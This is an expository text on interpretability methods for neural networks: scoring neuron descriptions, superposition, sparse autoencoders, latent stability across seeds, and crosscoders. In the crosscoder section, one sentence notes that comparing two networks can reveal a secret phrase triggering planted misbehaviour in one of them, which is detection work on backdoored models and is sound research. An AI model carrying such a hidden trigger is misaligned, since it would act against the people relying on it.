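Each cell in the table gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second. Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but choosing different examples changed them almost completely. With two different sets of examples, the ten best-scoring latents overlapped about as much as expected by chance, whether scored by simulation or detection. Researchers should therefore score neurons on several independent samples before calling one clearer than another.

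### The variance-reduction test

Gurnee and colleagues tested names for their universal neurons without a simulator. They first read examples by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests for properties they had seen or expected. Each test gives every token a label y, which is 1 if the token has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Some tests use the token's spelling, such as whether it contains a digit, and others use grammatical labels from standard software. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

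variance reduction = 1 − [ (1 − β) × σ²(v | y = 0) + β × σ²(v | y = 1) ] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, σ² is a variance, and β is the share of tokens with the property. For the neuron in the scoring example and the label "parentheses and the text inside them", β is 4/8. The four labelled tokens have activations of 6, 8, 10 and 0, with a variance of 14. The other four all have activations of 0, so their variance is 0. The variance over all eight tokens is 16, so the result is 1 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 14)/16 = 0.56.

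For a yes-or-no label, the fraction of variance removed equals the square of the correlation between label and activation, here 0.75². A name that removes half the variance therefore has a correlation of about 0.71.

This step uses labels again, but only as a check. The neuron was selected because it has counterparts in other networks, so it stays on the list of neurons to explain even if it fails every test. Gurnee and colleagues say that their tests left many interpretable neurons uncategorised, especially those for topics, which are hard to label automatically.

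The test also works for labels with many values, such as a word's position or identity, if we average the within-group variance across groups. But rare values inflate the result. A word that occurs only once has no variance within its group, so its identity explains its activation perfectly. If 1,000 tokens contain 500 different words, word identity will explain about half the variance of random noise. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how much of the result is an artefact.

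### The top neurons in translation networks

Most of the highest-ranked neurons in Bau and colleagues' English–Spanish network mainly tracked a word's position or its identity. In the ranking by maximum correlation, position explained 92% of the variance of the first neuron, and word identity explained 94% of the variance of the third. For another top-ten neuron, position explained 77% and word identity 48%. The two shares can overlap because some words tend to occur in particular positions.

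Neither property explained four of the neurons in this top ten well. Judging by its number and rank, one of the four is the network's best detector of noun phrases. Its activation is positive on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on the rest, such as "Regional" in "the Regional Service Centre". It classified words as the beginning, the interior or the outside of a noun phrase with 79% accuracy. The best noun-phrase neuron in each of the other 14 translation networks reached between 64% and 77%.

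Besides the neurons for parentheses, tense and list items, Bau and colleagues found neurons for month names, numbers, adjectives, plural nouns and auxiliary verbs. Unlike the list-item neuron, most of these track familiar categories that a list of concepts written in advance could have included.

### Neuron families in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons of GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, into a few families:

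| Family | Example | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single words or parts of words | "on" | First two layers |
| Letters | "b", and more weakly tokens that begin with it | A subgroup of the first family |
| Previous word | Active after a token that contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6, counting from 0 |
| Position | Activation depends on the distance from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
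| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular depth |
| Topic or context | Places in Japan, medical abstracts, text not in English | Not reported |

Interpreting the single-word neurons takes some care, because GPT-2 has different tokens for "on" depending on whether it is capitalized or has a space before it. Some neurons respond to all versions and others only to some, and near-duplicate neurons differ in this way too. A name such as "the word 'on'" could hide which versions a neuron responds to.

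For topics, the researchers used the source of each text and hand-labelled groups of related words. These labels are coarse, so a neuron for places in Japan and one for Japanese history might both match a label for text about Japan. Only reading examples would tell them apart.

### How a list can return unnoticed

Some naming methods choose from a fixed vocabulary, so they have the same weakness as a list-based search. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) compared images that strongly activate a neuron with images that barely activate it, then used a program to search for an expression that separates the two sets. The candidates came from objects that people had marked in the images, linked to a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts. The program could therefore suggest "crosswalk" or "ceiling fan", but not a texture,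 a camera angle or an unmarked object.

They tested the names on new images from the web. Of 64 neurons, 32 passed the main test by activating on at least 80% of the images for their label. In a second test on separate images, 29 of the 32 responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to others. The other three were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field". The "field" neuron had an average activation of 1.15 on images of fields and 1.11 on other images. It could pass the first test without being specific to fields because that test used only images of the named concept.

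Free-text descriptions aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but they still depend on the available inputs and on the concepts the describing model generates. Feldhus and Kopf warn that such models often produce broad, generic summaries. Generating many descriptions helps only if at least one contains the right concept.

### Changing a neuron to test its name

If a neuron encodes tense and the network uses it, changing the neuron should change the tense of the output. Bau and colleagues tested this on the English–Spanish network. They ran the encoder on an English sentence, then replaced the neuron's activation on the chosen word with

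α = μ₁ + s(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activation for the property they wanted to remove and μ₂ its average for the one they wanted to produce. If s is −1, the new activation is μ₂, and a more negative s pushes it further. The decoder then produced the translation, and software checked the tense of the corresponding Spanish word.

| Attempted change | English words tested | New tense only | Old tense still present | No tensed word found |
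|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1,225 | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Present to past | 3,235 | 49% | 9% | 42% |

Changing a single neuron removed the old tense from more than 90% of the translations but produced the new one less reliably. Some words may have lacked a tensed counterpart in Spanish even before the change. At the setting with the best success rate, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points, so the intervention did little other damage.

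Other properties were harder to control. Changing the top five neurons for each property succeeded in at most 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network spreads these properties over more neurons. That is plausible, but changing more neurons did not help, so other explanations are possible.

To select the neurons for these success rates, they labeled words in the translations by tense, number or gender and picked the neurons that best predicted the labels. The experiment therefore shows that single neurons can control a known property, but it doesn't test concept names found by searching without a predefined list.

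The size of the change also matters. For "The interested parties", a small change to a number neuron turned the Spanish plural "Las partes interesadas" into the correct singular "La parte interesada". A larger change produced "Gran útil", which is singular but meaningless. To change tense in selected examples, Bau and colleagues set neurons to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. Neurons in this type of recurrent network can only output values between −1 and 1, so these results show how the decoder responds to values the neurons can't produce, which is weak evidence about their normal role.

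A name based only on a neuron's inputs can suggest the opposite of its effect. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, are active far more often when the next token does belong to that set. Judged only by its inputs, such a neuron seems to predict years. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and help calibrate the prediction. *ADAG* (2026), an automated system, therefore uses one set of instructions to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to.

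### Plausible names in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so good descriptions of its parts cannot be evidence of learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models with copies given random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on both, had a language model describe 100 latents from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings the scores were similar, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word had a different random representation.

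The descriptions of latents in the random networks can still be accurate. Even a random network processes the same word in a similar way each time, so some latents can respond reliably to a single word, and "the word 'on'" then describes such a latent correctly. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

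Heap and colleagues studied latents, so the result may differ for individual neurons. But a researcher can easily run the same check on neurons by describing and scoring those from a random copy of the network, then comparing how much of the variance in activation the current word explains in each network. If a neuron's name refers to context and the current word explains little of its activation, the name is less likely to be an artefact of this kind.

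### Names across languages and rewordings

A neuron's name usually comes from the most common kind of text in the sample, and may not fit other text. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* on latents of Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing the words.

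Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose published descriptions referred to meaning, such as "political leaders". If the description is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases where it wasn't:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
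| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to selection, because every latent was chosen for responding to the sentence in English and Russian. This selection doesn't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets. In layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin, although the words were the same. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of text that were most common in training.

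The test counts a latent as active only if it responds at the last token of the sentence, and a related latent may have responded instead. Even so, a description such as "political leaders" can be accurate for English but fail on a third of Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. It makes sense to test a neuron's name in the same way, on rewordings and on every language where it should apply.

### Neurons with several meanings

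A single description can also fail because the neuron is polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that gives each neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o drafts long descriptions and splits them into simple statements. A clustering program groups similar statements, and GPT-4o then revises one statement from each group up to five times, using the simulation score as feedback.

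Liu and colleagues applied the system to 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer, and the average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Revision improved the averages by about 0.05 to 0.10. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Choi and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues chose the neurons that were active most often. Such neurons may have more meanings than the rarely active ones that tend to have counterparts in other networks.

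The number of meanings is uncertain because the system groups statements about the neuron, not the inputs. For one Llama neuron, the system produced three descriptions: the name "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each description includes the one before it. The neuron may therefore respond to a single concept with varying strength.

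Another neuron received separate descriptions for brand names that merge two words, parts of web addresses, and programming terms written without spaces. The description "words joined without a space" might cover all three. Before concluding that a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher should look for a broader description like this one and score it on examples from every group. It should predict the activations about as well as the separate descriptions do together, and also predict that the neuron stays off elsewhere. If no single description does both, the neuron probably combines several concepts.

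## When a concept is spread over many neurons

Two networks can encode the same concepts and still have few matching neurons, because superposition may group the concepts differently in each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can undo much of this grouping before a researcher compares the networks. However, training an SAE twice on the same network can produce different results.

### How mixing lowers the best correlation

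Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much mixing weakens a match. Suppose one network gives a concept z₁ its own neuron, while each neuron in another network mixes n concepts equally. If the concepts are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, a neuron in the second network that includes z₁ outputs

b = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)/√n,

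where dividing by √n keeps the variance at 1. Only the z₁ term contributes to the correlation with the first network's neuron, so

r(z₁, b) = 1/√n.

A neuron that mixes three concepts has a correlation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with a neuron in another network that represents only one of them. The correlation is even lower if both networks mix concepts but group them differently. Two neurons that each mix n concepts, with only one in common, have a correlation of 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n.

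| Concepts per mixed neuron | Pure neuron and mixed neuron | Two mixed neurons with one concept in common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With a baseline of 0.15, a pure neuron has an excess correlation of 0.56 if its counterpart in the other network mixes two concepts, but only 0.43 if the counterpart mixes three. With three, the usual threshold of 0.5 would exclude the pure neuron just because the other network stores the concept differently.

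Regression from all the neurons of another network can recover a rotated concept, but it cannot fully undo superposition. Suppose two networks each store three uncorrelated concepts, z₁, z₂ and z₃, in two neurons. Network 1 has the neurons z₁ and (z₂ + z₃)/√2, and network 2 has (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₃. The best linear prediction of z₃ from network 1 has a correlation of 0.71 with z₃ and misses half its variance.

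### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. If h is the list of the layer's activations on one word, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z has one number for each latent, and there are usually many times more latents than neurons. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and ĥ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

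‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z),

which rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. In the simplest design, σ sets negative values to zero and the penalty is the sum of the latents' activations. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the k largest values. Neither design uses labels, so an SAE can find concepts that nobody listed.

A small example shows how this can separate more concepts than there are neurons. Suppose two neurons store three concepts, each as a direction 120 degrees from the others:

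| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An SAE could have three latents, each of which takes the dot product of h with one of these directions and replaces negative values with zero. If only concept 1 is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the latents are 1, 0 and 0. Each latent tracks one concept, although neither neuron does.

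If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The SAE identifies the right concepts but halves their strength. No other weights in this kind of encoder would give the correct strengths both for one concept alone and for two at once, so the method depends on concepts rarely occurring together.

A researcher can use latents instead of neurons throughout the search. Each latent has one activation per word, so the researcher can correlate it with latents in another network, rank it, and describe the inputs that activate it. The researcher ablates a latent by subtracting its activation times its direction from h.

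### Matching latents instead of neurons

Longon and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data with 64 known concepts, each present 10% of the time. They trained pairs of small autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 neurons that differed only in their random seed. The two networks in a pair grouped the concepts differently. When they compared how neurons mixed the concepts that both networks had stored, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5.

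They then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network and matched the latents. Average agreement rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons, and approached the maximum of 1 for the pair with 32. Agreement fell for the pair with 8 neurons, perhaps because those networks had stored few concepts in common.

Results for image networks were also mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks and two vision transformers on 50,000 images. In the transformers, matching latents gave better agreement than matching neurons at both layers tested. In ResNet50, matching latents improved agreement in a deep layer but reduced it in an intermediate one. They suggest that the intermediate layer holds simpler concepts that are already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits.

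In regressions, one network's latents generally predicted a second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. ResNet50's latents also predicted human brain responses to pictures 13.9% better than its neurons did. But predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every pair except the toy networks with 32 neurons, probably because the errors of two imperfect SAEs add up. Nobody has a true list of concepts for a real image network, so better agreement could also come from new representations that the SAEs construct.

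### Two different tests of a latent

If a latent has no counterpart in another network, that network may lack the concept, or one of the SAEs may have divided the activations differently. Two tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | What differs | How to compare latents | What a good match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the SAE on the same network | Only the SAE | Similarity of their directions | The latent doesn't depend on one SAE run |
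| Train SAEs on different networks | The networks and the SAEs | Correlation of their activations on the same inputs | The networks share the concept |

The usual measure of similarity between directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It can't directly compare directions from different networks, because their neurons have no common numbering.

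Retraining on the same network also gives an upper limit on the overlap to expect between different networks. If only 70% of latents reappear after retraining, finding counterparts for 70% in a different network is no evidence that the networks differ.

### How many latents reappear after retraining

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents of one SAE one to one with those of the other to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

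The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training for longer increased the overlap in Pythia, while adding latents reduced it. In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared latents tended to be harder to describe, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying text that activates it. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Few people would list this concept in advance, and a search based on the other SAE could have missed it.

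A much larger experiment shows which latents tend to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent they calculated

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a similar direction) / 95,

where "similar" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average is far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different networks, and the reappearance rate doesn't require the encoder weights to match.

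Stable latents carry most of the information the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. They used the word "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones.

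### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

The individual directions of unstable latents change between SAEs, but together they occupy much the same part of the activation space, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of another SAE's unstable latents as the second SAE's own main directions did.

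They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane and each SAE learned a different set. A researcher could study such a plane as a whole, since its individual latents depend on the seed. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all of them in GPT-2.

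Training for longer didn't remove the instability either. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more, as these results for GPT-2 with about 60 active latents per token show:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
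| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several different numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstructed GPT-2's activations more accurately had fewer stable latents. Stability also distinguished SAEs trained on GPT-2 from SAEs trained on a random copy of it. Scores for descriptions can fail to show this difference.

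### When the extracted concepts are unique

Retraining shows whether results vary in practice. A mathematical theory can show when they must agree. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that a mixing function turns into activations. Suppose two researchers explain the same activations with different concepts, and a function τ converts one researcher's concepts into the other's. Under some technical conditions, τ must satisfy two requirements:

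1. The converted concepts still meet the assumptions about concepts, such as independence or sparsity.
2. The mixing function that goes with them is still of an allowed kind, such as linear.

If the only functions that satisfy both are harmless ones, such as reordering the concepts, then the concepts are identifiable.

In the earlier example, the second network mixes "plural" and "past" through a 45-degree rotation. Linearity alone allows both networks' versions, but also requiring independence rules out the second. When all four verb forms are equally common, "plural" and "past" are independent, but the second network's neurons aren't, because one outputs 0 exactly when the other doesn't. If both concepts followed bell curves with equal variance, the rotated variables would be independent too, and the ambiguity would remain.

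For SAEs, the relevant assumption is sparsity. Suppose at most s concepts are present at once and mixing is linear. The spark of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that can cancel out in a weighted sum. Squires and Ravikumar use their framework to derive a classic result: the concepts are unique, up to order and scale, if

spark > 2s.

This is partly because if two different combinations of at most s directions gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that sums to zero. A spark above 2s rules this out.

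In the example of three concepts in two neurons, the directions sum to zero, so the spark is 3. This is enough if concepts occur one at a time, but if two can occur together, the spark must be above 4. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could then mean that concepts 1 and 2 are both present, or that concept 3 has a strength of −1, since the theorem allows negative strengths. The 20 artificial concepts in a plane also fail the condition. Any three directions in a plane can cancel out, so the spark is at most 3, but the experiment combined eight concepts at a time, which requires a spark above 16.

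Ordinary SAEs assume linear mixing and sparse concepts but don't enforce the condition on the spark, so they have no such guarantee. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that fits exactly, and an SAE on a real network has neither. But the theorem allows more concepts than neurons, unlike Zhou and Klindt's theorem about one neuron per variable.

### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

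Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace much of the instability to the encoder. An SAE estimates all the latents' activations in a single step, and the errors then influence how training adjusts the directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input it searches for the activations a that minimise

½‖h − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ × (sum of a), with no negative activations.

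In the example with two concepts present, this gives each concept a strength of 0.9 if λ is 0.05, compared with 0.5 from the encoder. The penalty causes the remaining error, so ConSDL then readjusts the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, which restores both to 1. ConSDL also penalises very similar directions that are active on the same input.

The method was tested on two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Across seeds, the average similarity of matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation of matched activations was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competitor on each measure, so the main improvement is in the correlation of activations.

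On Pythia-160M, sparse coding alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents permanently inactive, and the similarity of directions across seeds was only 0.29. Adjusting the strengths as well raised that similarity to 0.84 but left 3,191 duplicates. Adding the penalty on similar directions removed the duplicates and lowered the similarity across seeds slightly, to 0.81.

ConSDL also found narrower concepts than an ordinary SAE did. On an image model, the SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. ConSDL takes more compute to train than an SAE, and the experiments don't show whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

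### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried a simpler change, adding a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of active latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Much of this rise in the share of reproducible latents comes from having fewer latents in use. In the setting with 40 active latents per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents in use. The number of reproducible latents went from at most about 330 (under 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), so it perhaps doubled while the share rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents from the start would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

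They also added latents' directions to the model's activations while it generated text, and checked whether the text changed as the descriptions implied. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. This rate counts only latents with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting all of those as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

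### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can learn identical directions and still activate different latents on the same input. They also prove that both the directions and the activations become nearly unique if the reconstruction is accurate, the latents occur in varied combinations, and the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular to one another.

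They made three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. They allowed negative activations, penalised overlap between directions that might be active together, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that takes five steps. For each input they measured the overlap between the sets of active latents in two SAEs trained from different seeds:

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
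|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full method was nearly perfect on artificial data with independent random directions, but less stable than the ordinary SAE on both real networks. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to training that fails to find the best solution. For a language model like Pythia, their results support allowing negative activations and leaving out the other two changes.

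A researcher can also combine existing SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. This method requires training several SAEs, but a researcher who has tested stability already has them.

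### Comparing latents across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents from two language models at a time. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated best with its own. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

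They then tested whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two models. For example, if the latents for "anger" and "fear" have similar directions in one model, their partners should have similar directions in the other. To measure this, they applied SVCCA to the latents' directions, treating each pair of latents as one data point. The score for layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

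Groups of latents about one topic also tended to match. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, latents for emotions scored 0.83 and those for countries 0.72, compared with about 0.15 for random pairings. Between two Gemma models, latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the models arrange some shared concepts similarly, but it doesn't show what share of all concepts the models have in common. The filters had already removed most pairs, and requiring a common word favours pairs with similar meanings. The Gemma and Pythia comparisons also used small samples of 22,500 to 30,000 tokens. A latent active on 0.2% of tokens would be active on only about 45 tokens in the smallest sample. A search for unlisted concepts should use far more text and rank each latent by its own correlations,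 with the same baselines as for neurons.

### Shared SAEs and crosscoders

Matching two sets of latents after training combines the errors of two SAEs. Lan and colleagues mention two alternatives, universal SAEs and crosscoders, which learn a single set of latents for several models.

A universal SAE gives each network its own encoder and decoder. During training, one network's encoder converts its activations into latents, and the decoders use those latents to reconstruct the activations of every network. A latent works well for every network only if its concept is present in all of them, so the design favours shared concepts.

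A crosscoder reads the activations of both networks at once. For networks A and B,

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)
ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A
ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B.

Each latent has one activation but two directions, d_A and d_B, which are columns of D_A and D_B. Their lengths show how much the latent contributes to each reconstruction. After scaling both networks' activations to a similar size, a researcher can calculate

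share in B = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 0.5 indicates that both networks have the concept, a value near 0 that only A has it, and a value near 1 that only B has it. A crosscoder can therefore find concepts that neuron matching ranks last, such as a secret phrase that triggers planted misbehaviour in one network, if the training text includes the phrase.

The penalty that keeps latents sparse can make a shared concept look exclusive. In a common version, it is proportional to the latent's activation times the sum of the two lengths. Suppose a concept contributes strength s to one network's activations. The crosscoder chooses the contribution c that minimises

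(s − c)² + λc,

so c is s − λ/2, or 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in A and 0.15 in B gets contributions of 0.8 and 0. The share in B is then 0, although B also encodes the concept. To catch such cases, a researcher can check whether the latent's activation predicts any of the activations in B that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

Crosscoders are also a kind of SAE, so their latents may depend on the seed. A latent that seems exclusive to one model should appear again, and still be exclusive to that model, when the researcher retrains the crosscoder with a different seed. As with neuron matching, both networks must divide the text into the same units.

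### Choosing between neurons and latents

Studying neurons takes less compute than studying SAE latents, because the neurons already exist. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on a billion tokens by default. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But only 2% of the latents in one of the 5-million-token SAEs strictly matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE, and training on 50 million tokens raised the share to 29%. An SAE trained on little data can therefore reconstruct a layer well without supporting claims about particular latents.

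Neurons are also more faithful than SAE latents, because the network itself computes a neuron's activation, while an SAE only approximates the layer. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 missed about 11% of the variance, and this part may contain concepts too. When ablating a latent, a researcher should subtract its contribution from the original activations rather than replace the whole layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Otherwise the measured damage includes the SAE's errors.

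Latents are the better choice when neurons mix too many concepts, but they don't always correspond to one concept either. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents from image models with concepts that people had labelled. Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did. They explain that a concept such as "striped belly" may split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Larger SAEs matched the labels better, but they tended to respond less reliably to the difference between paired images that differed in one property. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes.

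For most searches, it makes sense to start with the hidden units of the MLP blocks, where about 200 neurons were enough to explain verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Training SAEs would be justified if the top neurons need several unrelated descriptions, if regression predicts a neuron well but no single counterpart exists, or if ablating the top neurons has little effect on a behaviour. Residual stream coordinates match only slightly better than random mixtures, so SAE latents are the natural starting point there.

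Five SAEs with different seeds are enough for a basic stability check. Suppose a researcher keeps a latent from one SAE if it reappears in at least three of the other four. A latent that reappears in 95% of SAEs has about a 99% chance of passing, while one that reappears in 5% has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance. Latents that fail belong on a separate list, because some, like the one for Supreme Court citations, may still have a clear meaning. Ablating them in the original network would show whether any affect its output.
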